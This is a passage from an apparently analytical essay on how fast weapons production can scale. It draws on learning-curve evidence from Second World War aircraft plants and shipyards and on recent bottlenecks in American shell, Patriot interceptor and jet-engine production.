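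Rootes also built complete aircraft at a new site, Speke, and Ritchie thinks the heavy spending on its plant was more than justified. So a car firm could run a self-contained aircraft factory. But Speke's first target was 40 Blenheims a month, a sixth of Castle Bromwich's planned capacity. Castle Bromwich's size probably did as much harm as choosing a car maker to run it.

Dividing the engine between firms had drawbacks. One late firm delayed four others, and the factories were mostly clustered in Coventry, which German bombers devastated in November 1940. Production there stopped only temporarily, partly because machine tools are hard to destroy. When the ministry set up a second group in 1939 to make Bristol's Hercules engine, it organised four firms in two pairs, with each pair able to make the complete engine. The car firms had some experience by then, so this does not show that the ministry's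 original plan would have worked in 1936. Ritchie calls the case for dividing the work between firms in 1936 overwhelming.

### How much time preparation saved

If the Air Ministry had waited until September 1939 to approach the car makers, and they had worked at the same pace, they would have delivered the first Mercury engines in late 1941 and reached the target rate in the spring of 1942. Instead, the group was delivering 342 a month when the war began. On that basis preparation saved about two and a half years, but this is probably a little too high, because a government at war would not have hesitated over orders as the ministry did in 1937. Two years is a reasonable estimate, and is close to the American average for a new engine plant.

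Preparing for a war saves at most the time between the decision to prepare and the start of the war. The Air Ministry approved the Castle Bromwich factory roughly a year before the war, so preparing saved about a year, but the factory still produced no aircraft in the first nine months of fighting.

Starting early meant committing to designs that might soon be out of date. The shadow factories needed finished drawings, and in 1936 the only modern bombers close to completion were the Battle and the Blenheim. By the time the factories began production in 1938, the Battle was obsolete and there were better designs than the Blenheim. Austin's plant had been tooled at great expense to make only 1,000 Battles. This was less of a problem for the later schemes, because the best designs of 1938 and 1939 remained useful, with modifications, until 1945.

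The plants that existed by 1939 also delivered less than the planners expected. Before the war the Air Ministry had predicted 1,413 aircraft for March 1940, but industry delivered 860. Ritchie takes these figures from M. M. Postan's official history, *British War Production*. Some factories were changing to new aircraft types, others had lost workers to the armed forces, and the RAF was so short of spare parts that it had asked for them at the expense of complete aircraft.

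Aircraft output then rose from 2,381 in the first quarter of 1940 to 4,607 in the third. Ritchie credits both Beaverbrook's emergency measures and the factories the Air Ministry had planned between 1938 and 1940, though Beaverbrook's admirers gave him the credit. Part of the gain from the emergency measures was temporary, because factories used up stocks of materials and cut spares from the intended 15 to 20 per cent of output to less than 6 per cent of the production of complete aircraft. Deliveries fell again in the last quarter, when those stocks had run down, working hours were shorter and bombing was disrupting production.

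Historians disagree about how good this record was. In *The Audit of War*, Correlli Barnett argued that the failings of wartime aircraft production came from the same weaknesses that later caused Britain's industrial decline. Ritchie rejects that view and blames the early delays mainly on the technical change from biplanes to metal monoplanes. David Edgerton, whose work Forbes discusses, describes the British state as unusually well organised for making weapons. Forbes concludes that democracy put Britain at a disadvantage, because the government had to bargain with firms and local councils instead of commanding them. The Mercury scheme gives his conclusion only limited support. Contract talks lasted 20 months, but building went on at the same time, and late drawings and Humber's blower seem to have caused more delay.

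Sources disagree less about how much firms from outside the aircraft industry produced. Hornby credits them with 12 per cent of British wartime aircraft, or 22 per cent including Castle Bromwich, and more than 45 per cent of heavy bombers. The established aircraft firms made the rest, largely in plants the state had paid for, and relied heavily on subcontractors.

### Educational orders and foreign money

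The nearest American equivalent was the educational order, a small contract that let a firm learn to make a weapon before a war. The War Department had asked for these orders since 1927, but Congress did not authorize them until June 1938. It provided $34.5 million for the fiscal years 1939 to 1941. The Air Corps received nothing before 1940, partly because the Army's other branches had a stronger claim and partly because aircraft firms did not want the government to train competitors. The Air Corps then got $14.5 million, of which $11 million came in 1941 for Ford, Chrysler and Hudson to prepare for bomber work. The expansion was under way by then, so educational orders could have saved little time in aircraft production.

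From the spring of 1938 until the outbreak of war, Britain and France ordered more than 1,500 aircraft in the United States, mostly trainers and older models. An arms embargo interrupted sales until November 1939. In March 1940 President Roosevelt agreed to release the latest American models, and Britain and France ordered about 6,000 combat aircraft in April and May. After France fell, Britain took over the French orders.

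These contracts also paid for factories. By February 1941 the two governments had committed about $123 million to plant extensions and faster production. The floor space of American aircraft, engine and propeller plants grew from 9.5 million square feet in January 1939 to 25.5 million in January 1941. Engine plant space nearly quadrupled. Foreign money directly paid for 6.3 million square feet at ten leading manufacturers, about two-fifths of the total increase. The prospect of more foreign orders encouraged firms to build some of the rest themselves.

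*The Army Air Forces in World War II* credits this expansion with bringing peak American production forward by as much as a year. That estimate is the historians' judgement, not a calculation, but it is plausible because much of the building was under way before the large American programme began in June 1940.

The extra factory capacity did not produce aircraft at once. Under an Anglo-American agreement of July 1940, factories were to make 12,899 military aircraft by the following April. They made 6,933, according to *Production Planning and Organization*, another chapter of *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, and Britain had priority for many of them. At the end of March 1941 the Air Corps' main combat command had 543 combat aircraft, only 38 of which it considered fit for modern combat. General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, had accepted a small force for the time being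 because aircraft built too early would be obsolete by the time the country needed them. Preparing factories in this way shortens the later wait for weapons but does not supply weapons in the meantime.

### What latent capacity consists of

Buildings were often the easiest part to provide. By 1940 Britain was finishing most of its new factories before it had machines to put in them. In June 1941 the Ministry of Aircraft Production was waiting for 13,000 machine tools, and another 12,000 were installed but idle for lack of equipment. Firms could also adapt existing buildings. A group using the depots of London's public transport authority came to build about 30 Halifax heavy bombers a month with very little new construction.

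Lists of firms were even less useful by themselves. American officials surveyed some 20,000 plants before the war and earmarked about half for particular kinds of munitions. They had no power to place orders based on the surveys, and by July 1940 the allocations were mostly meaningless.

Drawings, tools and people were harder to replace. Humber had a factory under construction but could not tool it without drawings. Castle Bromwich had the floor space for 240 Spitfires a month but lacked jigs, complete tooling and a working system for managing the flow of parts. *Shadow factories, shallow skills?* describes managing mass production as a skill the aircraft industry needed from the car makers. Rolls-Royce complained that the shadow factories still depended on the aircraft firms for knowledge of design, materials and production methods. The Mercury scheme worked largely because Bristol provided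 that knowledge.

Trained staff also need continuing work. A government can leave a building or a machine tool idle for a few years, but workers without orders to fill soon find other jobs. In 1938 the Air Ministry held back the faster Mercury firms while Humber caught up, and Rover expected to dismiss many of its workers in the new year.

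## Why each unit takes less labour than the last

The first 500 engines from Britain's Mercury group cost almost 50% more than the next 500. Most manufacturers of complicated products see a similar fall, which can raise a plant's output without any new hiring. Engineers use the term "learning curve" for this fall in labour or cost per unit as cumulative output grows. Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, described it in 1936 from two sets of records, each covering fewer than 150 aircraft.

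### Wright's law

Wright found that on logarithmic scales, the cost of an aircraft plotted against its number in the production sequence lay close to a straight line. As an equation,

labour for the nth unit = labour for the first unit × n^(−b)

where b sets how steeply labour falls. Each doubling of n multiplies labour by 2^(−b). On an "80% curve" that factor is 0.8, so each doubling of cumulative output cuts labour by 20 per cent, and b is −ln 0.8 / ln 2, or about 0.322.

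Johnstone (2024) gives the example of a product that follows an 80% curve and whose first unit takes 20,000 hours of labour. The second unit takes 16,000 hours, the fourth 12,800 and the eighth 10,240. The 1,000th unit comes after just under ten doublings and takes 20,000 × 1,000^(−0.322), or about 2,160 hours, which is 11 per cent of the labour for the first.

If the plant has 200,000 hours of labour a month, it could make ten units a month when each takes as many hours as the first, and 92 when each takes as many as the 1,000th. It would build its first thousand units in about 16 months, compared with 100 months if labour per unit never fell. Most of the saving comes early, because each doubling requires the plant to build as many units as it has already made. The 100th unit takes about 4,540 hours, while going from the 1,000th to the 2,000th saves only about 430 more hours per unit. Making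 a million small drones would involve about 20 doublings, which may explain part of the fall in drone prices.

The law has two versions. The equation above applies to each unit separately, but according to Ahern and Ritschel (2025), Wright found that the average cost of all units so far fell by a constant percentage each time output doubled. If the average follows an 80% curve, the 1,000th unit takes about 1,470 hours, a third less than in the example. An "80% curve" is ambiguous unless the source specifies which version it uses. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer also state Wright's conjecture as applying to one model of aircraft at one plant, so an industry that keeps adding plants and models may not see the same fall.

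### Two bombers

The B-17 heavy bomber, built at Boeing's main plant in Seattle, is one of the best-documented cases. Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences* reconstructs it from wartime records. The five aircraft that Boeing delivered in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour each, about 71 years of work for one person. By August 1944 the average had fallen to 15,316 hours. Both figures include subcontractors' work but exclude engines and guns. The price fell much less, from $242,200 to $144,824, because materials made up most of the cost.

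In Mishina's fitted curve, labour per aircraft falls by 27.9 per cent with each doubling of cumulative output, but a simpler calculation gives a lower rate. Boeing had delivered roughly 6,000 of the production version by August 1944, about ten doublings from the first five. Labour per aircraft fell from 142,837 hours to 15,316 over that period, or about 20 per cent per doubling. The curve is only a rough summary, and Mishina found that it differed systematically from the actual hours throughout 1944.

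Labour per unit can keep falling steeply even at a plant with a lot of experience. History of War reports that a B-24 took 24,800 hours of labour at Consolidated's San Diego plant at the start of 1943 and 14,500 by January 1944. The plant had delivered at least 1,123 B-24s by the start of 1943 and roughly tripled that total during the year, so labour per aircraft fell by nearly 30 per cent with each doubling of cumulative output.

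Boeing's workforce was getting less experienced, so workers getting better at their jobs probably doesn't explain all of the fall in labour per plane. Many of the skilled men who had built the early B-17s joined the forces or became supervisors. Boeing employed fewer than 1,000 women in 1941 and 16,000 by early 1944, and most of these women had held a factory job for only a year or two when the plant set its records. The number of direct workers peaked at 21,083 in February 1942 and then stayed around 17,000.

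Investment in new plant does not explain the later gains either, because Boeing had made 96 per cent of its wartime investment at the site by the end of 1942. It had equipped the plant to build 75 bombers a month, but delivered 362 in March 1944. Mishina attributes the gains to how the plant organised the work and moved parts through production. The average time an aircraft spent in the plant fell from 1.48 months in late 1942 to 0.48 months in 1944, so the same floor could handle about three times as many. The plant's tooling superintendent gave much of the credit to more accurate tools, which made parts interchangeable and so reduced rework during assembly, which took about 80 per cent of labour hours.

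### Liberty ships

For decades, economists' favourite evidence of learning was the Liberty ship, a standard welded-steel cargo ship. Sixteen American yards delivered 2,580 Liberty ships in four years, the largest production run of any ship design. An early study by Searle found that labour per ship fell by 12 to 24 per cent each time a yard's cumulative output doubled. The table gives figures for the four largest yards from Thompson's *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (1997).

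| Yard | Liberty ships built | Hours, first ship | Hours, last ship | Days, first ship | Days, last ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calship (Los Angeles) | 336 | 1,735,000 | 475,000 | 273 | 48 |
| Richmond No. 2 | 351 | 1,164,000 | 352,000 | 159 | 27 |
| Bethlehem-Fairfield | 284 | 1,199,000 | 465,000 | 244 | 40 |
| Oregon | 330 | 1,058,000 | 530,000 | 253 | 25 |

Thompson found in the government's records that both the ships and the equipment at these yards had changed. Earlier researchers had treated both as constant and used the yards to test the effect of growing experience alone.

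Earlier studies measured a yard's capital by its number of ways, the berths where workers assemble a hull before launching it. That number hardly changed, but the yards kept adding cranes, welding equipment and workshops. At Calship, the ways and supporting facilities approved in early 1941 accounted for only a third of the eventual investment. Officials approved $2.8 million for prefabrication and welding in January 1942, after the yard had started 19 ships, and $1.9 million for more cranes and welding equipment that June. Because capital and cumulative output grew together, leaving out the new capital would make its effect look like an effect of experience.

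Quality fell too. Yards paid bonuses for fast work. Poor supervision and defective welds left more than 10 per cent of the fleet with fractures, some of them disastrous, and ships that took less labour were more likely to crack. The first ships also took unusually long because the yards were still unfinished. Thompson estimated that low labour productivity on roughly the first dozen ships could explain perhaps half of the wartime productivity gain.

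One objection is that experience may have taught managers which cranes to buy, so that some of the learning was in the new equipment. Thompson replied that the big investments at Calship came directly after the government enlarged its orders. This is reasonable evidence about when managers invested, but experience could still have influenced what they bought.

The 1997 draft of Thompson (2001) concluded that almost nothing was left for learning to explain at Calship. The published version made a milder claim. Including the new capital data changed the estimates of learning, and the yards had achieved part of the productivity gain at the expense of quality. This claim is easier to defend because the stronger one rested on a single yard. The fall in hours per ship was real, but achieving a similar fall in a new production ramp-up would probably take continued investment as well as practice.

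### Whether demand made plants more productive

Thompson's results also leave open whether output raises productivity or productivity raises output. A plant that is efficient for any reason will make more, so high cumulative output can result from productivity rather than cause it. The wartime government probably strengthened this effect by giving orders to the plants it expected to deliver. Ilzetzki (2024), in *Learning by Necessity*, tried to separate the two directions of causation using archival records from American aircraft plants.

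Manufacturers had to send the AAF a detailed report each month, and the AAF audited them frequently. The working-paper version, Ilzetzki (2023), covers 83 models and 61 plants, and treats each of the 204 combinations of plant and model as a production line. The reports give the labour hours that went into the last aircraft each line delivered that month, along with each plant's floor space in use and the hours worked on each shift. Ilzetzki found that lines with more cumulative output had already been more productive over the preceding year, so the usual learning-curve estimates partly reflect productivity raising output rather than experience raising productivity.

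To get around this, Ilzetzki used changes in orders that came from shifts in military strategy, not from how well a particular plant was performing. For example, demand for bombers surged after Pearl Harbor, and demand for fighters rose again in 1943 as the AAF accepted that bombers needed escorts. For each line, he counted only the part of its output that he could predict from the output of all other lines making the same broad type of aircraft. The estimate would therefore reflect a general rise in bomber orders, but not orders that one bomber plant won because it was well run. He also compared lines within the same months, which removes any improvement common to the whole industry.

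In the working paper, a 1 per cent increase in demand raised output per hour by about a third of 1 per cent within a year. Total factor productivity, output relative to labour and capital together, rose by a similar amount. Plants therefore met roughly a third of the extra demand by becoming more productive and the rest by using more labour, floor space and equipment. An earlier version, Ilzetzki (2021), estimated the effect at a fifth of 1 per cent, so its size is uncertain.

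The gains were larger in plants that were already short of capacity. Ilzetzki measured capacity use by how fully each plant used its shifts early in the war. When demand rose, gains in output per hour were about 60 per cent larger in plants above the median than in the others, and gains in total factor productivity were twice as large. Plants in tight labour markets showed a similar pattern. Ilzetzki calls this "learning by necessity". A plant without slack can't meet new orders by adding a shift, so it has to change how it works. The stretched plants were more likely to adopt assembly-line methods, and they sent more work to outside suppliers and did more to keep absenteeism down.

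The evidence that demand affected the average plant is stronger than the evidence that the effect was concentrated in stretched plants. Stretched plants were also older, averaging 139 months against 60 for other plants, so age might explain some of the difference. Ilzetzki found that the result holds when he allows for age, but the published study's online appendix reports an F-statistic of 3 for that check. The statistic measures how well the strategic shifts predict orders, and economists usually want at least 10. Ilzetzki also acknowledges that he cannot cleanly separate learning from the benefits of larger scale, because current and cumulative output rose together.

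Across the industry, extra labour and capital still accounted for most of the growth in the number of aircraft produced. Labour and capital each grew about 2.5-fold between the start of 1942 and the peak, while the number of aircraft grew about 3.5-fold. The gain in productivity is much larger if output is measured by weight.

### Productivity across a whole economy

Gains on particular production lines did not make American manufacturing more productive overall. Field (2023) estimates in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* that total factor productivity in manufacturing fell by 5.1 per cent a year from 1941 to 1945, or almost a fifth in total, and by 1.4 per cent a year from 1941 to 1948. The second figure is probably more reliable because it compares two peacetime years, when factories made a broadly similar mix of goods.

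Field, quoted in a book review on the history site Bunk, attributes this to firms having to switch to unfamiliar products and then losing time to shortages. Some firms hoarded scarce materials, components and even workers, which left capacity idle elsewhere. He argues that historians have concentrated on the recoveries and ignored the losses that came first.

Field and Ilzetzki can both be right, because a line making its 1,000th bomber can be far more efficient than it was at its tenth even while manufacturing as a whole is less efficient than when the same people made cars. Ilzetzki's method would not detect a loss common to all plants, and Field's totals do not show what happened on a single line. Field's result suggests that a country starting to scale up production can use a great deal of labour and material at once on the early units of many new products.

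German armaments output roughly tripled between February 1942, when Albert Speer became armaments minister, and the summer of 1944. Speer credited his reorganisation of industry, and many later accounts of this "armaments miracle" agreed. Economic historians including Lutz Budrass, Jonas Scherner and Jochen Streb have since argued that much of the growth came from investment made before he took office and from firms learning as they made the same weapons in longer runs. In the aircraft industry, labour productivity was already rising before 1942, and the Air Ministry, not Speer, controlled production until 1944.

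Speer may still have helped by allocating materials better. But, as with Beaverbrook in Britain, part of the rise would probably have come anyway from plants his predecessors had started.

### What learning does for a ramp

Learning can multiply a plant's output once production is running, but it does little to speed up delivery of the first unit. The War Department ordered 512 B-17Es in July 1940, and Boeing delivered the first five 14 months later. Boeing had already built 134 earlier B-17s, but the new version made about three-quarters of its tools obsolete. Construction of the Calship yard began in January 1941, and the yard delivered its first ship in February 1942. The delay in starting production at Willow Run also came before Ford had completed any bombers to learn from.

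Learning also depends on continuing to make the same thing. Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, writes that when a manufacturer changes a design, labour per unit jumps, then falls quickly back towards the old curve. This pattern is common enough that engineers call it a "scallop". A new model essentially restarts the curve, and its first unit takes about as much labour as the first unit of the previous model.

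Small changes need not disrupt production so much. Boeing made 1,549 engineering changes to the production version of the B-17, mostly in response to combat experience, but labour per aircraft kept falling. It introduced the changes in blocks of aircraft built to the same standard, so the line did not have to change with every unit. Larger changes did reduce productivity, as when Consolidated's San Diego plant started making the PB4Y, a naval aircraft developed from the B-24, and when Douglas moved production of its C-54 transport from Santa Monica to a new plant in Chicago.

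In Johnstone's example, the first plant has built 150 units, the last of which took about 3,990 hours. If a second plant keeps 80 per cent of what the first has learned, its first unit takes about 7,190 hours, roughly what the first plant needed for its 24th. Losing 20 per cent of that learning therefore sets the second plant back by about 126 units. The 80 per cent is an assumption, and a plant that received poor drawings or little help might keep much less.

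Knowledge seems to pass more easily between people at the same plant. In a study of a modern car plant described by Chicago Booth, Levitt, List and Syverson found that defects per car fell by more than 80 per cent in the first eight weeks. A second shift started in the eighth week, after its workers had spent a week watching the first, and it did not have the first shift's high initial defect rate. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, found that the wartime shipyards lost little, and possibly none, of their knowledge. Together with Boeing's experience, these findings suggest that much of the knowledge is in tools, layouts and routines. A plant can therefore lose many workers and keep most of its gains, as long as it keeps making the same product.

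Even a steep learning curve raises output only if labour or floor space limits production. If a plant is short of engines, spending fewer hours on each airframe lowers the cost but does not produce more finished aircraft.

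## Why shells, missiles and engines ramp slowly

A weapon needs all of its parts, so a plant short of rocket motors can't make up for them with extra airframes. The scarcest input therefore limits output, however much a government spends on the others. This explains much of why US output of a fairly simple artillery shell rose less than threefold in the four years after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, even though the United States spends more on its military than any other country.

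### The slowest-input rule

If inputs can't replace one another,

output = the minimum, over all inputs, of (supply of the input / amount needed per unit)

Suppose a missile plant has 20,000 hours of assembly labour, 6,000 kg of propellant and 60 seekers (the devices that find the target) each month. Each missile takes 200 hours, 50 kg and one seeker. There is enough labour for 100 missiles and enough propellant for 120, but the seekers limit output to 60. If the government triples the assembly labour, the plant has enough for 300 missiles but still makes 60. If the government also triples the supply of seekers, to 180, output only doubles, to 120, because the propellant runs out.

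The rule is a simplification, because a plant can draw on stocks of a scarce part for a while, and engineers can sometimes redesign a weapon to do without the part. The rule also applies only to the rate of output, not to the wait for the first unit. A motor that takes 30 months to arrive can delay the first missile by 30 months, but it doesn't limit the rate after that if the plant has enough motors on order.

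### American 155 mm shells

The US Army and most of its allies use 155 mm shells in their larger howitzers. A complete round has a steel body filled with explosive, a fuze, a primer and a propellant charge. These parts often come from different plants, according to Portal Obronny's *USA wydały miliardy na amunicję. Produkcja 155 mm wciąż daleko od celu*. One plant forges and machines the bodies, and another fills them with explosive and packs them.

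In early 2022 the United States made about 14,000 rounds a month. Ukrainian forces were firing about 8,000 a day, according to Task & Purpose, enough to use up a month of American output in less than two days. The U.S. Army aimed to make 100,000 a month by October 2025, but later moved the date to mid-2026. At the time of the delay, the Army put its output at 40,000 a month, according to Defense Daily's *Army’s Goal To Build 100,000 155mm Rounds Per Month Delayed To Mid-2026*.

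The Pentagon's inspector general gave a lower figure of 36,000 rounds a month in March, according to a July 2026 report quoted in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026). An Army representative confirmed that the figure still held in July. Production that rises from 14,000 to 36,000 rounds a month in about 49 months doubles every three years, whereas American military aircraft production doubled about every ten months between 1940 and 1944.

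Army officials had made larger claims. Urbaniak (2025) wrote for the Army in August 2025, in *New production facility opens to streamline Army artillery production*, that monthly production had "nearly quadrupled" since 2022. In February 2026 the Army's acquisition chief, Brent Ingraham, told Congress that the Army could make 56,000 shells a month (Breaking Defense, 2026). Four times 14,000 is 56,000, so both claims may come from the same estimate, probably one of capacity.

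The inspector general mainly blamed the supply of shell bodies. Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) gives the figures for each plant.

| Plant making shell bodies | Planned monthly output | Output in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | about 10,000 |
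| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Total | 101,000 | about 46,000 |

That month, these plants made about 10,000 more shell bodies than the Army received finished rounds, so bodies may not have been the only limit. Some may have been waiting for a plant to fill them, or another part may have been short.

By May 2024, the bottleneck in shell production had moved at least once. When the Mesquite plant opened that month, Major General John Reim, who ran the Army's ammunition programmes, said that metal parts had been the limit at the start of the war but that explosives and propellants now were. Roaten reports in *Energetics, propellants limiting factor for army munitions goals despite funding* that the Army's plant in Iowa could then fill 30,000 shells a month. In saying that metal parts were no longer the limit, Reim was presumably counting on the shell bodies that Mesquite was about to make.

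The Army then invested heavily in filling shells. It expects its plants in Iowa, Arkansas and Kansas to be able to fill 140,000 a month by December 2027, but without Mesquite, the other three plants that make shell bodies would supply only 71,000 a month even at their planned rates. The Kansas plant opened in April 2026 with a planned capacity of 12,000 a month, according to *The U.S. Army and Day & Zimmermann inaugurate new artillery load, assemble* (Chambers, 2026). Most of the new filling capacity can't add to output unless the supply of bodies catches up.

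The Mesquite plant failed because of an attempt to save time. The Army ordered it from General Dynamics in November 2022 and spent $469 million on it. The company bought machinery designed for an older shell, the M107, and tried to adapt it to the slightly longer and heavier M795. Officials knew the process was unproven, but the machinery was available and they expected this to be faster than waiting for new equipment. By March 2026 the plant had not made any shell bodies that met the specifications.

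Inexperience doesn't seem to explain this, because General Dynamics had made shell bodies at Scranton for 20 years and also ran Wilkes-Barre, the one plant that met its target. General Dynamics is now replacing the machinery. The Army's latest plan is for Mesquite to make 20,000 bodies a month and for other suppliers to make another 9,000 by December 2028. With the 71,000 from the older plants, that would bring output to 100,000 a month, more than three years late. Even this may be optimistic, because the inspector general noted that the Army had not explained how Mesquite would reach its new rate.

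### Europe and Russia

The European Union also missed its target. In March 2023 it promised Ukraine a million artillery shells within a year, but it had delivered only about half by the deadline. Governments could meet the pledge from their own stocks, so the deliveries overstate new production.

One German plant has done better than Mesquite. UNN's *The new Rheinmetall plant has already delivered tens of thousands* (2026) reports that the arms maker Rheinmetall built a shell factory at Unterlüß in 15 months and opened it in August 2025. Rheinmetall expects the factory to make 140,000 shells in 2026 and to reach full capacity in 2027. Full capacity is 350,000 shells a year, or about 29,000 a month, which is close to Mesquite's original target. Mesquite was also built quickly, opening 18 months after the Army ordered it. If Rheinmetall keeps to its schedule, it will still take around three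 years to get from the start of construction to full capacity, close to the 31-month average for American aircraft plants in the Second World War.

Russia makes far more shells than the United States. In early 2024 NATO officials estimated its output at about 250,000 artillery munitions a month, a figure that covers several calibres and may include refurbished old shells. Russia had kept more of its Soviet-era ammunition industry, so its higher output is partly due to capacity it already had and isn't good evidence that it can build new plants faster.

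### Patriot interceptors

Patriot is an American air-defence system, and its newest interceptor, the PAC-3 MSE, can shoot down ballistic missiles. Lockheed Martin, which assembles the interceptor, delivered 620 in 2025. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Scaling Patriot Production* (2026), the United States and its partners fired at least 1,700 Patriot missiles in five weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, which was nearly three years of production.

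New orders will take years to arrive. FPRI gives a production lead time of 24 months for the interceptor and 30 months for its solid rocket motor. The Army requested 3,203 interceptors in its budget for the fiscal year starting in October 2026. Park reports in *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* that deliveries should start in May 2029, 31 months after that fiscal year began. Mark Cancian, Park's colleague at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, said in July 2026 that the missiles then arriving were ones the government had funded in 2023 (Oliverio, 2026).

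Park divides the wait into three parts. For JASSM, an American cruise missile, officials expect to take six months to sign a contract once the fiscal year begins. The first missile should arrive 36 months after that and the last 11 months later, so the full order takes 53 months. Some of that time is spent in a queue, because lead times lengthen when a manufacturer has more orders than it can handle or delivers to other countries first. A government that put its own orders first could get its first missiles sooner without any increase in production.

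Final assembly doesn't seem to limit Patriot output. Park gives a surge rate of 2,000 interceptors a year with existing tooling, about three times what Lockheed delivered. But every interceptor needs a radar seeker from a single Boeing plant in Huntsville, Alabama, which delivered only 650 to 700 in 2025. FPRI calls the seeker the primary bottleneck, while Gulf News' *Trump says the US is 'building more weapons than ever'* names solid rocket motors as the biggest constraint. The 2025 figures fit FPRI's view, because Boeing delivered only slightly more seekers than Lockheed delivered missiles. Motors could become the limit once Boeing makes more seekers, partly because L3Harris, the established maker of Patriot motors, also supplies motors for Tomahawk and several other missiles.

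In January 2026 the Pentagon and Lockheed agreed to raise production of the PAC-3 MSE missile to 2,000 a year by 2030. Starting from 620 in 2025, output would double about every 35 months, almost as slow as the rise in shell output. In October, Boeing (2026) announced a contract worth about $14.7 billion to triple seeker production. The same month Lockheed ordered $1.6 billion of motors and other parts from Northrop Grumman, a second supplier. Northrop is building a new plant for them that should be fully operational in early 2028, according to Defense Daily's *Northrop Grumman Nabs $1.6 Billion Lockheed Martin Order For PAC-3 MSE Propulsion*. Until then it will use its existing plants.

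Production also ramps slowly because past orders were small. The United States bought an average of only 225 Patriot interceptors a year over the previous decade, so suppliers had little reason to pay for plants that could make thousands. The same was true of Tomahawk, for which orders averaged 86 a year. A country with large, steady orders would probably start from a much higher production rate.

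Manufacturers can add capacity for some parts quickly. Defense Daily's *Lockheed Martin Gets GM Defense-Made PAC-3 MSE Components* reports that General Motors' defence subsidiary delivered its first batch of housings for the interceptor 22 days after signing a contract on 6 August 2026. This was only a first batch, not mass production, and the company may have started work before signing. But GM already knew how to cast and machine metal, so a quick start is plausible. More housings won't increase interceptor output while seekers are in short supply.

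### Jet engines in the Korean War

American military aircraft production almost stopped after 1945. Monthly output fell from about 9,100 in March 1944 to 66 in 1946, according to the Aerospace Industries Association. The Korean War began in June 1950, and by late 1951 output had reached only 450 to 500 a month. It had doubled in about 18 months, and the government wanted it to quadruple in the next 24 months.

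Jet engines held the programme back. They took about three times as much labour to build as the engines of the Second World War, according to Time's *Mr. Horsepower* (1951), and orders took more than a year to fill. Engine makers were short of machine tools and of cobalt, tungsten and niobium, metals used in heat-resistant alloys. Chrysler and Ford were preparing to make jet engines or parts for them, but Time warned that their plants would not save the programme unless engineers found substitutes for the scarce metals.

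The shortage came partly from the decision not to mobilize the whole economy for war. Civilian manufacturers were still buying metal and machine tools, and military orders did not always come first. The government was also trying to create enough capacity to build 50,000 aircraft a year by 1953, so manufacturers had to spread their skilled staff over many new plants, which held down current output.

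The overload lengthened other lead times too. The wait for aluminium forgings rose from four months to 11, and for special bearings from six to 11. A typical patrol bomber had more than 137,000 parts, and gathering them took about twice as long as building the aircraft.

One aircraft company sped up part of the work with a machine that used a photoelectric eye to follow a drawing. A jet engine had more than 2,000 compressor blades, and making a master pattern for a single blade had taken nearly six months and cost more than $4,000. The machine cut this to three working days and about $100. It probably helped with designing new engines, but it did not ease the shortage of metals.

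Harold Boyer, who chaired the government's Aircraft Production Board, warned against limiting airframe production to match the supply of engines for long. If an aircraft plant slows down, its thousands of suppliers slow down too, lose trained workers and can't quickly return to their old rate. Boyer wanted to raise the supply of engines instead, and thought the delay came from ordering too few machine tools 16 months earlier.

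Fred Rentschler, the chairman of United Aircraft, which owned the engine maker Pratt & Whitney, had a rule of thumb for how fast the industry could grow even in an all-out effort. Output could reach three times its starting rate in the first year and seven times in the second, and after the third year only labour and materials would limit it. American acceptances of military aircraft in 1941 and 1942 were 3.2 and 7.9 times those of 1940, close to what the rule predicts. But Rentschler had been through that wartime expansion and may have based the rule on it, so the match isn't independent confirmation.

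### What makes a weapon slow to scale

Explosives and propellants (energetic materials) are probably the hardest input for car makers and other civilian manufacturers to supply. Making them requires specialised equipment and buildings that can contain an accident, and few civilian factories have either. The US Army is developing a plant in Kentucky, mainly to make the warhead explosives RDX and HMX, with almost $1 billion of federal money, according to ExecutiveGov's *Eighteen Munitions Plants in the Works, Trump Tells UN*. Rocket propellant also has to cure after workers cast it into a motor. Extra workers can't speed up curing, so making motors at a higher rate requires more casting and curing space.

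Precision machining can also slow production of an old and well-understood product. The US Army makes all its large gun barrels at one arsenal in Watervliet, New York. In 2024 Ukraine's heavy use of the American M777 howitzer created demand for more than 30 replacement barrels a month, which Watervliet could not meet. Military Times' *US Army seeks manufacturers for 155mm howitzer barrels amid boost in demand* (2026) reports that the Army is now looking for firms that could each make up to 10 a month within three years. A barrel is a steel tube up to 30 feet long that may need a chrome lining, and few firms have the machines to make one. An army that buys more shells will eventually need new barrels to fire them.

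Certification can stop deliveries even when a plant is producing. By July 2026 the US Army had received only 1.5 per cent of the new tank rounds due since 2021, according to Peck (2026) in *Production delays snag the US Army's new 120mm tank shell*. UA.News' *US Army received only 1.5% of planned new tank rounds* puts this at 180 of 11,947 rounds and reports that the fuze has been unreliable. A government at war could relax its standards to get more ammunition, and sometimes this would be sensible, but a faulty shell can explode in the barrel and kill the crew.

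Relying on a single supplier makes all of these problems worse, because no other firm can fill the gap while the supplier fixes its process. The Army had one source for the tank round, as it did for gun barrels, and responded to the delays by ordering another 10,000 rounds from the same company. FPRI says qualifying a new supplier for a Patriot component takes several years, so a government that waits for a shortage to start looking may get little benefit before the war ends.

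Designers can avoid some of these limits by choosing parts that are easier to get. CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* contrasts Tomahawk, which takes 34 months from contract to first delivery, with a cheaper cruise missile from Anduril. The Pentagon signed a framework agreement for the cheaper missile in May 2026 and expects the first 1,000 in 2027, though Anduril has yet to show it can meet that date. Small drones, which Ukraine came to make by the million each year, need even less precision machining and certification, but armed ones still need explosives.

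## State money and command powers

In the summer of 1940 the American aircraft programme stalled because manufacturers would not sign contracts. Factories had not yet run short of metal or engines. By 20 August the War Department had signed for only 343 combat aircraft in 100 days, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. At that rate, ordering the 50,000 aircraft Roosevelt had called for would have taken about 40 years.

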